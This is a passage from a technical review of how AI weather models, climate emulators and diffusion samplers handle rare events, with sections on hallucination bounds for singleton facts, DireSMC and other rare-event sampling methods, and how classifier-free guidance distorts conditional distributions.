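The control forecast these storms about as well as the version trained on everything, but the version trained without strong cyclones failed. Its forecasts for Hurricane Lee in 2023 all kept the storm's pressure above 980 hPa, while nearly all those of the other two versions fell below 970. When started from a storm stronger than any in its training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken. Yet all three were equally good at forecasting ordinary global weather. A score averaged over the whole globe weights events by frequency, as the training loss does, so errors on rare events barely affect either one.

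The model could apply what it learned from strong cyclones in one ocean to storms in another. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones in only the Western Pacific or only the North Atlantic from the training data, the model still forecast that storms there would intensify, often to well below 970 hPa, though it was less accurate on most of them than the version trained on all the data. Strong storms outside the tropics, with equally low pressures, stayed in every training set but did not help the model forecast strong tropical cyclones. Those storms have different physical causes and a different relationship between wind and pressure.

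The same distinction explains an apparent success at extrapolation. In April 2024, a storm brought 60 mm of rain in 12 hours to the area around Dubai, where rainfall in the training data had never exceeded 33 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI models GraphCast and AIFS forecast over 50 mm five days ahead. The training data included similar storms elsewhere with as much rain or more. When the researchers capped the rain from those storms at 30 mm and trained GraphCast further on the altered data, its forecast for Dubai dropped to just above 30 mm, although it still predicted the right pattern of winds and pressure. They use the term translocation for a model's transfer of what it learned from storms in other regions. Retraining from scratch would have been a cleaner test but cost too much.

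However, models only partly transfer what they learn from other regions. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) examined about 249,000 local records for heat, cold and wind in 2020. Three AI models were mostly better than the leading physics-based model at forecasting ordinary weather but worse at forecasting the records. Their errors grew almost in proportion to how far an event exceeded the previous record, as if the forecasts had a soft cap. This happened even though many of the record temperatures are normal somewhere else on Earth.

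A model can underpredict extreme rain even when its training data includes similar storms. Sun and colleagues also tested GraphCast on five storms with 90 to 100 mm of rain in 12 hours, and it forecast only 30 to 60 mm, although its training data included similar storms with up to 126 mm. Sun and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to neural networks' tendency to learn large-scale patterns better than small ones, which smooths out sharp peaks of rain. Most of these weather models also give a single forecast and learn by minimising squared error, which favours an average over any sharp outcome.

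Models that sample many possible forecasts avoid some of that averaging. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested three of them on 178 cyclones. The best, FGN, located about 90% of the 41 storms they scored from 2025 more accurately than the main physics-based ensemble did. But both FGN and GenCast, a diffusion model, underestimated peak winds. ERA5 also understates the strongest cyclone winds, so a model that matched it perfectly would do the same.

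More data on rare events can help. The model in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* was trained on a database of historical cyclones as well as on global weather. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of track, intensity and size were on average as accurate as leading operational models' forecasts made at least a day closer to the event. For storms with no historical examples, Sun and colleagues suggest adding simulated ones from physics-based models to the training data. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) pairs an AI emulator with a physical climate model to simulate such extremes.

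A model's output is not necessarily accurate when it goes beyond the range of its training data. In *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles*, Paciorek and Cooley (2025) analysed 10,560 years of weather simulated by an AI climate emulator and found extremes outside the range of its ERA5 training data. They caution that researchers still need to establish whether such emulators are fit for quantifying such extremes. Observations cover only decades, so researchers have little data to check these extremes against.

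### Facts that appear once in the training text

For text, the clearest theoretical result concerns facts with no pattern behind them, such as the birthdays of people who aren't famous. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, define the singleton rate as the share of training examples whose prompt appears with an answer exactly once. They prove a lower bound on the errors of a base model, meaning a language model that has learned only to predict text. For N training examples and birthdays with 364 possible wrong answers, the bound is

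error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

with probability at least 99%. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It compares how much probability the model and the data give to one set of responses, those that the model gives a probability above 1/364. If the singleton rate is 20%, N is 100 million and δ is zero, the model must give a wrong birthday at least 18% of the time.

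The argument uses an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If one training example in five is a singleton, meaning that the person's birthday appears only once in the data, then about one new prompt in five will concern a person whose birthday was not in the data. The bound covers errors on these unseen birthdays. The researchers use singletons to estimate those errors, but a model may have memorised every birthday it saw once.

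The model could avoid these errors by replying "I don't know". But if the training texts usually state a date, a model that mostly replied this way would be miscalibrated. Kalai and colleagues show that the miscalibration δ equals the size of the slope of the training loss as one scales the probabilities of that set of responses up or down. If the slope is not zero, some rescaling lowers the loss, so ordinary training pushes δ towards zero and the model guesses.

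Errors are still avoidable, since later training can teach a model to admit ignorance, though this worsens its calibration. The bound also assumes that each answer is random and independent of the others, so it does not cover rare prompts that a general rule can answer.

The bound is also an average over all prompts and becomes weak for small groups. If a group of obscure prompts has only 10,000 training examples, the term with N is 0.90, and the bound is almost uninformative. Calibration can be poor within such a group even when it is good on average, because the group contributes little to the loss.

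### When common data can teach the rare case

A model can be right about a rare event that is absent from its training data if the event shares its structure with common ones. Take the two normal variables with a correlation of 0.4, and suppose there are 25,000 training pairs. On average, fewer than one of them has X above 4. But fitting a straight line to all the pairs estimates the slope to within about 0.006, which puts the average of Y at X = 4 at 1.6, to within about 0.02. Nearly all of this precision comes from the ordinary pairs, and the estimate is this accurate only if the relationship stays linear out to X = 4.

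Language has many such regularities. Few texts are likely to state how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", but counting letters follows a rule. Kalai and colleagues found that in 2025 the language model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and correctly counted one. A model can't use any such procedure to work out a birthday that is missing from its training data.

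Common and rare events must share structure, and the model must have learned that structure in a form that applies to both. The laws of physics are the same for weak and strong cyclones, yet FourCastNet did not generalize from weak to strong ones. Even the version trained on all storms failed to reproduce the balance between wind and pressure near a cyclone's centre, which suggests that it could forecast strong storms because it had seen similar ones. Chalumeau and colleagues tested newer models, which did somewhat better. Those fine-tuned on operational weather analyses reproduced how wind and pressure vary together, once the researchers set aside errors in overall strength.

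Common data cannot show whether a pattern continues into the tail, because several patterns may fit the common data equally well and differ only in the tail. The most direct check, which Sun and colleagues used, is to withhold the most extreme known cases, retrain the model and compare its output with those cases. Retraining takes a lot of compute, and the check can test the model only as far as the most extreme case on record.

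## What does it cost to sample a rare event faithfully?

Filtering, which statisticians call rejection sampling, produces samples from a trained model's own conditional distribution, p(x | E), errors included. Each sample takes 1/p(E) draws on average.

Subedi and colleagues report that the climate emulator generates 1,024 Julys in about 155 seconds on one H100, a high-end AI chip. At that rate, drawing a July above the one-in-100,000 threshold takes about four hours on average, and there is a 37% chance that 100,000 draws will include none. Their reference set of nine million Julys took about 370 hours.

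After N draws, the relative error in an estimate of p(E) is about 1/√(N × p(E)). An error of 10% therefore requires about 100 successes, or ten million draws for this event. Methods that need less computation make the event more common during sampling, then correct the estimate for that change.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws from a distribution q that favours the event, instead of from p. Each draw gets an importance weight, p(x)/q(x), which is below 1 if q produces x more often than p does. To estimate p(E), we add up the weights of the draws that land in E and divide by the total number of draws. The draws in E, counted in proportion to their weights, also approximate p(x | E).

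It takes about 3.2 million ordinary draws to estimate, to within 10%, the one-in-31,600 chance that a standard normal number exceeds 4. If we draw instead from a bell curve centred on 4, about half the draws exceed 4. We give each of those draws, x, the weight e^(8 − 4x), and about 450 draws from this curve give the same accuracy.

Sourav Chatterjee and Persi Diaconis proved a general rule in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* (2018). The number of draws needed is roughly

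exp( KL(p(· | E) || q) ).

The estimate is reliable with many times more draws than this and probably far off with many times fewer. The rule is sharp when the logarithm of the weight varies little across the target distribution. In the example, the divergence is 10.4 nats for ordinary draws, so the rule gives about 31,600 draws. For the shifted curve, the divergence is 1.5 nats, which gives about 4. Reducing the error to 10% takes roughly 100 times as many draws in both cases.

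When q is the unconditioned model, the divergence is −log p(E), as the first section showed. Its exponential is 1/p(E), which is also the average number of samples rejection sampling needs. A better method therefore has to start from a distribution closer to the conditional one, and each nat of divergence it removes cuts the number of samples needed by a factor of about 2.7.

A badly chosen q can give a wrong estimate with no visible sign of error. Suppose the event is a number above 4 or below −4. The curve centred on 4 produces a number below −4 less than once in a quadrillion draws. A few hundred draws would give about half the correct probability, with a small spread, and every sample would be above 4. Draws below −4 would have enormous weights, but almost certainly none would appear.

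Even exact samples of a rare event aren't enough to work out how rare it is. Subedi and colleagues show this with an event of probability 0.0069, using exact samples from a slightly smoothed conditional distribution. From 25,000 of these samples alone, they estimated p(E) at 0.198, about 29 times too high. The calculation has to compare the event with everything outside it, and the samples contain almost nothing from outside. When the normalising constant of the smoothed distribution was also supplied, 100 samples gave an estimate within 1%.

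### Splitting the event into stages

Splitting avoids the single large comparison by writing a rare event as a series of less rare ones. At 1.5°C of global warming, one in 1,000 of the emulator's Julys is at least 5.81°C above the pre-industrial average in the Northwest. One in ten of those reaches 6.50°C, and one in ten of those reaches 7.10°C. So

P(at least 7.10) = 1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/100,000.

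Each factor is much easier to estimate than the product. Suppose we split an event of probability one in 100,000 into five stages of probability 1/10 and can draw independent samples at each stage. With N draws per stage, the relative variance of the product is about 5 × 9/N. Estimating the probability to within about 10% then takes 4,500 draws per stage, or 22,500 in all, compared with ten million for rejection sampling. For an event of one in ten billion, split into ten such stages, it takes 90,000 draws, compared with a trillion for rejection sampling.

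The hard part is getting samples at each stage. In a simulation that unfolds over time, one can copy the runs that have reached a stage and continue each copy with new random numbers. A finished map of July can't be continued this way because it has no next step. Subedi and colleagues note that turning samples above one threshold into samples above a higher one is hard without further training. However, a diffusion model produces many noisy intermediate maps before the finished one, and these can serve as the stages. Sequential Monte Carlo moves a population of weighted samples, called particles, through these denoising steps, copying those with high weights and dropping those with low weights. This saves little computation if the particles only start moving towards the event near the end of denoising, so the method also needs a way to steer them.

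### The ideal steering

The best possible steering uses the probability h(x) that a partly finished output x will end in E if the model continues as usual. Doob's h-transform, named after the mathematician Joseph Doob, changes the probability of each step to

ordinary probability × h(next state) / h(current state).

By Bayes' rule, this is exactly the probability of the step given that the run ends in E.

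Ten tosses of a fair coin make a small example. At least nine heads come up with probability 11/1,024. After a first head, the chance of finishing with at least nine is 10/512, and after a first tail it is 1/512. The h-transform therefore makes the first toss heads with probability

1/2 × (10/512) / (11/1,024) = 10/11.

If the first toss is tails, every later toss must be heads. Continuing in this way produces each of the 11 successful sequences with probability 1/11, which is the correct conditional distribution, and no run fails.

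*Conditional Diffusion Guidance under Hard Constraint* (Guo, Tang and Xu, 2026) shows that, for a diffusion model, the transform adds the gradient of log h to the score. This is classifier guidance with a perfect classifier. The distribution of the starting noise also needs reweighting in proportion to h, but this matters little if the starting noise has little effect on the final output.

h is itself a rare-event probability. Near the start of denoising, it is close to p(E) for most noisy maps, and computing it means averaging over every way the model could finish denoising each map. Subedi and colleagues point out that the procedure is circular because the adjusted distribution of starting noise has p(E) as its normalising constant, so anyone who could use it would already know p(E).

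Practical methods use a look-ahead approximation, which treats the possible originals behind a noisy map as a bell curve around the network's estimate and computes the chance that the original lies in E. If the estimated July temperature is 6.1°C, the threshold is 7.1°C and the standard deviation is 0.5°C, the chance of reaching the threshold is 2.3%. If the estimate were 0.1°C warmer, the chance would be 3.6%. Guidance pushes the map in the direction that raises this chance, and the push weakens once the estimate is well inside the event. The approximation is good near the end of denoising but poor at the start, when the estimate contains little information about the final map.

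### How DireSMC works

DireSMC, the method that Subedi and colleagues propose, steers with this approximation and keeps track of what the steering has changed.

DireSMC first replaces the event with a smooth reward, because a yes-or-no condition such as "at least 7.1°C" has no slope to follow. The reward rises from nearly 0 below the threshold to nearly 1 above it and equals ½ at the threshold. Multiplying the model's distribution by this reward defines a tilted distribution, which is close to p(x | E) when the rise is steep.

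The method then draws N particles of pure noise, each with weight 1, and denoises them together. Each step adds the gradient of r, where r is the logarithm of the look-ahead reward times an adjustable strength factor. In the climate runs, the researchers left this guidance off for the first 15% of denoising, when the look-ahead is unreliable.

After each step, the method updates every particle's weight:

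log(new weight / old weight) = r(next) − r(current) − ½ζ²‖∇r‖² − ζ ∇r · ε.

Here ε is the random noise drawn in that step and ζ depends on the step size. The first two terms measure how much the particle's chance of reaching the event has improved. The last two give the probability of the move under the unguided sampler relative to its probability under the guided one. If guidance pushes a particle by 0.3 standard deviations, these last two terms multiply the weight by 0.71 when the noise adds 1 standard deviation in the same direction, and by 1.29 when it adds 1 in the opposite direction. The sampler already has all the quantities in the formula, so tracking the weights takes no extra runs of the network.

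When a few particles hold most of the weight, DireSMC resamples. It measures how evenly the weight is spread using the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. This equals N, the number of particles, if all the weights are equal, and 1 if one particle has all the weight. Once it falls below N/2, the method picks a new population at random in proportion to weight, so heavy particles are copied and light ones tend to disappear. It then gives every particle the average weight. An optional rejuvenation step makes small random changes to the particles so that copies differ.

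At the end, the method discards particles outside E and divides each remaining particle's weight by its reward, which removes the effect of the smoothing. The estimate of p(E) is the sum of these weights divided by N. The remaining particles are the samples, each counted in proportion to its weight.

### Why poor steering doesn't bias the estimate

The central theorem is that the estimate of p(E) is unbiased for any reward, number of particles and resampling schedule, as long as the guided sampler can make every move the unguided one can and rejuvenation is exact. Bad steering makes the estimate less precise, but its average over many runs is still p(E).

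An unbiased estimate can still be useless in a single run. If the true probability is 0.00001, a method that returns 0 in 99% of runs and 0.001 in the other 1% is unbiased. The samples have a weaker guarantee than the estimate, since they follow p(x | E) only as the number of particles goes to infinity.

A second theorem bounds the variance when there is no resampling:

relative variance ≤ (1/N) × [ (Z / (c × p(E)))² × (1 + χ²) − 1 ].

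Z is the average reward over the model's ordinary outputs, and c is ½, the lowest reward inside E. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the guided runs are from ideal ones. It equals the average squared ratio of a run's probability under ideal steering to its probability under actual steering, minus 1.

As the smoothing becomes steeper, Z approaches p(E) and the squared factor approaches 4. If the steering is also ideal and the starting noise has no influence on the final output, the bound is 3/N however rare the event is. A thousand particles then give an error of at most about 5.5%. With no smoothing and no steering, 1 + χ² equals 1/p(E), the average number of draws rejection sampling needs per accepted sample. Since 1 + χ² is never less than the exponential of the KL divergence, the bound agrees with Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule. Good steering reduces the number of particles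 needed because it brings the sampled distribution close to the target.

### Tests on a mixture and on hot, dry Julys

Subedi and colleagues first tested the method on points in a plane drawn from a mixture of seven bell curves. The event was a horizontal coordinate above a threshold, and its exact probability ranged from 0.0069 to 0.000014. They shaped the mixture so that points beyond the threshold form two separate clusters, and a faithful sampler has to reproduce both.

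With 1,000 particles, 1,000 denoising steps and the exact score, the average estimate over 24 runs was between 0.95 and 0.98 times the true probability. The standard deviation between runs was 6% to 8% of the true probability and hardly grew as the event became rarer. The samples had roughly the right distribution in both coordinates. A set of 1,000 ordinary draws would have a 98.6% chance of containing no example of the rarest event. The estimates were slightly low mainly because rejuvenation was only approximate. It was still worth using because, at the highest threshold, the spread between runs was 15% without resampling, 23% with resampling alone and 7% with both resampling and rejuvenation.

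The climate test used a pretrained emulator, 1,024 particles and 200 steps. The event was a very hot, very dry July in the Pacific Northwest. In the table, the reference probability comes from the nine million ordinary Julys, and the other figures come from 16 runs of DireSMC.

| Reference probability | Average estimate ÷ reference | Spread between runs | Speed-up over ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
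| 0.00314 | 0.97 | 7% | 9 times |
| 0.000212 | 0.99 | 11% | 47 times |
| 0.0000139 | 1.04 | 8% | 1,413 times |

The speed-up compares the computing time each method needs to reach the same spread, including the extra computation for guidance. It is imprecise because it is based on 16 runs. For the middle event, its 95% interval is 25 to 83 times. The reference for the rarest event has an error of about 9%, so the ratio of 1.04 does not indicate bias.

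The method also reproduced the link between heat and drought. In the rarest event, the heat and the dryness each had a probability of about one in 10,000. If they were independent, both would occur in one July in 100 million. The emulator produces both in about one July in 72,000, and DireSMC's estimate of this dependence was within 6% of the reference on average. A method that pushed temperature and humidity to their thresholds separately, without tracking weights, could produce hot, dry maps but would not show how often they occur.

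Individual runs can still go wrong. In one run for a dry July with a probability of one in 10,000, the descendants of a single particle came to make up much of the population. The estimate was 1.72 times the reference, and the samples came from the equivalent of only five independent families. Rejuvenation prevented the collapse in this case, but it gave no consistent improvement across the climate tests, and the researchers left it out of their main runs. Anyone using the samples should therefore check both their weights and how many distinct ancestors they have.

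### Weighing guided cyclones

Manshausen and colleagues calculate the weights differently. They use an emulator called Climate in a Bottle, which takes sea surface temperatures and the position of the sun as inputs. Its sampler is deterministic once it has drawn the starting noise, so it can also run backwards from a finished weather map to noise. They compute the map's probability density by adding up how much the sampler stretches or compresses the space between nearby points along the way. They do this twice for each guided map, once with guidance and once without, to get its importance weight, which they call an odds ratio.

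Applying guidance throughout denoising gave implausible values for part of the weight at low noise levels, so the researchers guided only a single step, at the intermediate noise level where cyclones take shape. That was enough to create a cyclone. At full strength, guidance produced a cyclone over the chosen location in nearly every map, but the weights varied wildly, so the researchers cut the strength to a tenth. Cyclones were still about ten times as common as in ordinary samples.

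They then compared about 4,700 guided September maps with as many unguided ones. Under the strictest definition, 38 of the guided maps and 6 of the unguided ones showed a cyclone over Miami. The weighted estimate agreed with the ordinary count and had a relative uncertainty of 34%, compared with 41% for the ordinary count. But each weighted sample took 33 times as much computing time as an ordinary one. For this event, ordinary sampling could have reached 34% with about one and a half times as many draws, which would have taken much less computing time.

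The event occurred in about one map in 800, which is not very rare, and the advantage of guidance should grow with rarity. Subedi and colleagues also used their mixture to compare the two weighting methods. With the exact score, 1,000 particles and each method's best guidance schedule, the spread at the highest threshold was 29% for the odds-ratio method and 7% for DireSMC. The odds-ratio method also needed 3.5 times as many network evaluations per sample. It cannot resample during generation because it has no weights until the maps are finished.

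### Learning the steering in advance

Guo and colleagues train a network to predict h. They run the unguided model many times and label each run 1 if it ends in E and 0 otherwise. They then train the network to predict this label from an intermediate state. Minimising the squared error teaches it the probability of ending in E from that state, which is h. Since a good estimate of h can have a poor gradient, one version of the method trains another network on the gradient directly, using how h and the state change together over a short step. After training, each new sample takes only one run.

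This moves much of the computation for rare events into training. If p(E) is one in 100,000, a million training runs contain only about ten successes to learn from. The method also has no importance weights, so any error in h remains in the samples. Every sample satisfies the constraint if h is exact, but not necessarily if h is learned.

The researchers bound the total-variation distance between the samples and the data conditional. In this bound, the term from the pretrained model's error grows as 1/p(E), the magnification described in the previous section. The term from the steering error does not grow this way, but only because they assume that the network learns the gradient of log h accurately everywhere, including in the rare regions where it has seen few successes.

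Their tests with known answers used fairly common events. One test sampled a normal variable with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, conditioned on exceeding 3, which happens 16% of the time. The cumulative distribution of the samples differed from the correct one by up to 6.9 percentage points, or up to 4.4 when they learned the gradient directly. Both gaps are modest but far too large to be due to chance.

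They also generated three-month histories of four stocks in which Tesla lost more than 5% over the last ten days. If h were exact, the right guidance strength would be w = 0. At that strength, an equal-weight portfolio had an average five-day return of −0.01% with the first version and −0.36% with the second, while histories filtered from the unguided model averaged −2.2%. They chose w = 4 and w = 1, which brought the averages to −1.3% and −1.1%, respectively. Stronger guidance compensated for part of the error in h, but it targets a distribution other than the conditional one.

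### Faithful to the model, with its errors

DireSMC's guarantee applies to the distribution that the unguided sampler produces, which differs slightly from the one the same network would produce with infinitely many steps. The researchers isolated this discretisation error in the mixture test by using the exact score and ideal steering. With a standard sampler and evenly spaced steps, the estimate for the rarest event was 17% too high at 50 steps, 3.7% at 200 and 0.75% at 1,000.

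For a given number of steps, the error grew as the event became rarer. Small errors matter more in the tail. For example, if the standard deviation of a standard normal distribution is set 1% too large, the probability of exceeding 2 rises by about 5%, and that of exceeding 4 by about 18%.

Errors in the learned score also grew with rarity. Subedi and colleagues trained a network on more than 160 million fresh samples from the mixture. It overstated the probability of the most common event by 4% and that of the rarest by 23%. DireSMC's average estimate for the rarest event was within 4% of the network's own probability and about 19% above the true one. Adding particles would make the estimate more precise but no closer to the true probability.

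Subedi and colleagues used a climate emulator to estimate the probability of a hot July at different levels of global warming, with the threshold fixed at 5.81°C. The estimated probability rose from about one in a million in a pre-industrial climate to near certainty at 4°C of warming. The accuracy of these estimates as forecasts depends on how well the emulator and the climate simulation behind it represent the effect of warming on extremes.

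Manshausen and colleagues found that the emulator Climate in a Bottle gets such an effect wrong. They studied the Antarctic heatwave of March 2022, when the temperature reached −10.1°C, 39°C above normal for the time of year. They trained a smaller diffusion model on Antarctic temperatures from Climate in a Bottle and computed the probability density it gave to the real temperature map. The density was typical for March. This is not necessarily an error, because the density of one exact map is different from the probability of a day at least that warm. But when they changed the sea temperatures supplied to the model, the densities of warm days changed in the right direction but too little. When they warmed the sea by 2°C, Climate in a Bottle itself made the Antarctic land colder, which is physically wrong, and an exact sampler would reproduce that cooling.

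## Does guidance sample from the conditional distribution when the model is exact?

The methods in the previous section use weights to correct for their steering, but most image generators steer without such a correction. *Generative Models* (2026) calls classifier-free guidance the dominant technique for making diffusion outputs match a prompt, and its standard form doesn't use these weights. We can isolate the effect of guidance by assuming that the model is exact, so both of the scores that guidance combines are correct at every noise level.

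With an exact model, the sampler draws from the conditional distribution at a guidance strength of w = 0. At higher strengths it generally doesn't, and its designers never meant it to. They raise w because trained models are imperfect. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, note that ordinary conditional sampling from text-to-image models tends to produce incoherent images that don't match the prompt.

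### The distribution guidance was meant to sample

For a class label or prompt z, the guided score from the first section is

(1 + w) ∇ log p(x | z) − w ∇ log p(x).

Without noise, this is the score of the tilted distribution

p(x) p(z | x)^(1+w) / Z,

where p(z | x) is the probability that a perfect classifier gives to the label z after seeing x. At w = 0, this is the conditional distribution. Higher values of w favour outputs that leave the classifier in little doubt. If it gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for one image and 0.5 for another, w = 3 makes the first image about 5.8 times as likely, relative to the second, as it is in the conditional distribution.

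When the output alone determines whether the condition holds, as with "a July of at least 7.1°C", p(z | x) is always 0 or 1, and raising it to a power changes nothing. The tilted distribution therefore equals the model's conditional distribution at every guidance strength w, so a sampler that drew exactly from the tilted distribution would also sample correctly from the conditional.

### Adding noise and tilting do not commute

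To sample the tilted distribution, a diffusion sampler needs the score of that distribution blurred by each level of noise. Guidance instead tilts the conditional and unconditional distributions after they have been blurred. Chidambaram and colleagues point out that tilting before blurring and tilting after it give different scores whenever there is any noise.

The difference is easy to calculate in an example from Bradley and Nakkiran. The condition c is a standard normal variable, and x is c plus another standard normal variable. The variance of x is 2 unconditionally and 1 given c = 0. At w = 2, the tilted distribution is normal with a variance of 0.5, and adding noise with a variance of 1 raises this to 1.5.

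Guidance adds the noise before tilting, so the variances become 3 and 2. Tilting then combines their inverses as 3 × 1/2 − 2 × 1/3 = 5/6, which gives a variance of 1.2. The guided score is therefore −x/1.2, while the correct one is −x/1.5. The sampler pulls too hard towards the centre at this and every other noise level above zero.

### Samples crowd at the far edge

Suppose there are two equally likely classes of numbers, one uniform between 1 and 2 and the other uniform between −2 and −1. No number belongs to both, so the tilted distribution for the positive class is uniform between 1 and 2 at every strength. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that a deterministic guided sampler with exact scores nevertheless concentrates its samples near 2, the end farthest from the other class. As w grows, the probability that a sample lands outside a strip next to 2 falls exponentially, and the strip slowly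 narrows. The classifier's certainty can't explain this concentration, because it is the same for every number between 1 and 2.

The theorem's constants are so loose that, for these intervals, it applies only when w exceeds about 10^19,000. But the effect appears at ordinary guidance strengths. When the researchers replaced the intervals with two squares and drew 500 guided samples, the samples already crowded at the far side at w = 3.

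Gaussian classes have no edge, so guided samples can keep moving outwards as w grows. For two equally likely classes with means of 1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 1, Chidambaram and colleagues prove that nearly all guided samples exceed √(w + 1)/4 when w is large. The tilted distribution also moves outwards, but only about as fast as log w. At w = 3, solving their equation numerically gives a median guided sample of about 2.3, while the tilted distribution peaks at 1.4 and the class median is 1.

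To explain this, Chidambaram and colleagues rewrite the guided motion as the ordinary conditional motion plus an extra push. The push is proportional to

w × p(other class | noisy x) × (average original in the right class − average original in the other class).

Early in denoising, the noisy sample could belong to either class, and the push drives it hard towards the right one. The push fades only when the probability of the other class falls to about 1/w, and by then the sample has shot past the interval. The ordinary conditional score then pulls it back. It reaches the far end of the interval when the noise has almost gone, too late to move further in. (If the learned score is wrong in the outer region, some samples never return.)

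They saw the same swing out and back with handwritten digits. With photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, the samples kept moving further toward the guided class as w rose and did not turn back. They suspect this is because photographic classes aren't cleanly separated.

In both cases guidance reduces diversity. It favours the members of a class that look least like anything outside it, and ordinary or ambiguous members disappear. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) describes a similar effect for guidance by a separate classifier, which pushes samples away from the boundary where the classifier is uncertain.

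### The result depends on the sampler

A deterministic sampler draws random noise only at the start, while a stochastic sampler also adds fresh noise at every step. With exact scores, infinitely small steps and no guidance, both produce the same distribution. Bradley and Nakkiran prove that with guidance they can produce different ones. In their example with c = 0, the tilted distribution has variance 2/(w + 2), the stochastic sampler's output has variance (2 − 4^(−w))/(2w + 1), and the deterministic sampler's output has variance 2^(−w).

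| Guidance strength w | Tilted distribution | Stochastic sampler | Deterministic sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.063 |
| 7 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.0078 |

Both samplers give too narrow a range of outputs, even compared with the tilted distribution. At w = 7, the standard deviation of the deterministic samples is less than a tenth of the conditional distribution's.

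Bradley and Nakkiran also show that, as the stochastic sampler's steps become infinitely small, each guided step amounts to two simpler ones. The first is a deterministic denoising step towards the conditional distribution. The second is a step of Langevin dynamics, a random walk that drifts towards more probable outputs, and it targets the noised-then-tilted distribution with twice the guidance strength. Many Langevin steps at each noise level would bring the samples close to that distribution, which has the correct form once the noise is gone, but guidance takes only one step per level.

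### An exact formula for guided samples

In *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, Jiang and Ma (2026) derive the distribution that the deterministic sampler does produce. If it starts from the usual noise, the density of an output x is proportional to

p(x | z)^(1+w) p(x)^(−w) × exp(−½ w(1 + w) D(x)).

The first two factors are the tilted distribution. D(x) adds up the squared difference between the conditional and unconditional scores along the path that ends at x, weighted by the rate at which the forward process adds noise. The formula therefore gives lower probability to outputs whose paths cross regions where the two scores differ.

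This explains the earlier examples. In the normal example, the scores differ in proportion to x, so the penalty is largest for outputs far from zero and narrows the distribution further. In the interval example, outputs near 1 come from paths that started far into the other class's side, where the scores differ most.

Jiang and Ma checked the formula on ten equally spaced points on a circle. The condition made four neighbouring points twice as likely as each of the other six. At w = 8, the tilted distribution gives each of the four about a quarter of the probability. But the guided sampler rarely drew the two outer points of the four, and it drew the least common of the four only a tenth as often as the most common. Across 200,000 samples, the formula's predictions were within about two percentage points of the observed distribution in total-variation distance.

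They also used the formula to redistribute the guidance over the noise levels. With constant w, the noisiest steps have up to 200 times as much weight in the correction as the cleanest ones. Shifting guidance away from the noisiest steps, while keeping the total the same, raised the ratio between the rarest and most common favoured points from 0.10 to 0.81.

### The missing term

Moufad, Janati and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance*, derive what guidance leaves out at each noise level. The score of the noised tilted distribution is

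guided score + w × ∇R,

where R is a Rényi divergence of order 1 + w, a relative of the KL divergence. It compares the clean originals that could lie behind a noisy image when the condition is known with those that could lie behind it when the condition is unknown. Its gradient points towards noisy images for which knowing the condition makes more difference, and this counteracts the crowding.

In the normal example at w = 2, the missing term is x/6 at a noise variance of 1, and it pushes outwards. At a variance of 0.01, the term is about 0.0145x, less than 1% of the full score. Moufad and colleagues prove that, under suitable assumptions, the term shrinks at least as fast as the noise variance. Guidance is therefore nearly correct at low noise but wrong at medium and high noise.

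Their method applies strong guidance only where it is nearly correct. It first generates an image with weak guidance or none, which preserves diversity. It then repeatedly adds a moderate amount of noise and removes it with strong guidance. They call this Gibbs-like, after Gibbs sampling, which also alternates between random updates. Small amounts of noise change the image slowly, but large amounts bring back the error.

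On ImageNet with EDM2-XXL, a large diffusion model, the Gibbs-like method lowered FID from 1.81 with standard guidance to 1.48 and raised recall from 0.65 to 0.68. FID measures quality as a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, and recall measures diversity by estimating how much of the variety in real images the generated ones cover. Limiting guidance to an interval of noise levels did almost as well, with an FID of 1.50 and recall of 0.68. The Gibbs-like method still targets the tilted distribution, so where classes overlap, even a perfect version would favour clear-cut examples.

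### Guidance in high dimensions

The examples so far have one or two dimensions, while an image has thousands. *Overshoot and Shrinkage in Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues, 2026) proves that guidance can recover the correct conditional distribution as the number of dimensions goes to infinity.

The main case has two equally likely clusters, each a bell curve with the same spread in every direction, and the distance between their centres grows in proportion to √d, where d is the number of dimensions. The sampler is stochastic and uses exact scores. Each dimension adds a little evidence about the class, so in high dimensions it is possible to tell which cluster a sample will end up in while the sample is still very noisy. With 200 dimensions, this happens at the noise level where the original data point is scaled down to about 7% of its size.

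Before that point, guidance pushes the sample towards the right cluster, but only along the line that joins the two centres. Afterwards, the other class has almost no probability, so the difference between the conditional and unconditional scores, and with it the push, becomes exponentially small in d. Most of the denoising is still to come. It proceeds as ordinary conditional sampling, and its fresh noise erases the displacement that guidance caused.

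Their simulations agree. With 200 dimensions, the spread of the samples along the line stayed at its correct value of 1.00 at guidance strengths of 1.5 and 20. With five dimensions, it shrank to 0.85 at a strength of 1.5 and 0.83 at 20, and the samples overshot the centre of the cluster.

In another simulation, with 16 dimensions and w = 8, the error depended on when guidance was switched off. The correct mean and standard deviation along the line were 4 and 2. Using guidance throughout gave 5.56 and 1.68. Switching it off when the classes separated gave 5.29 and 1.87, and switching it off well before then gave 4.12 and 1.98.

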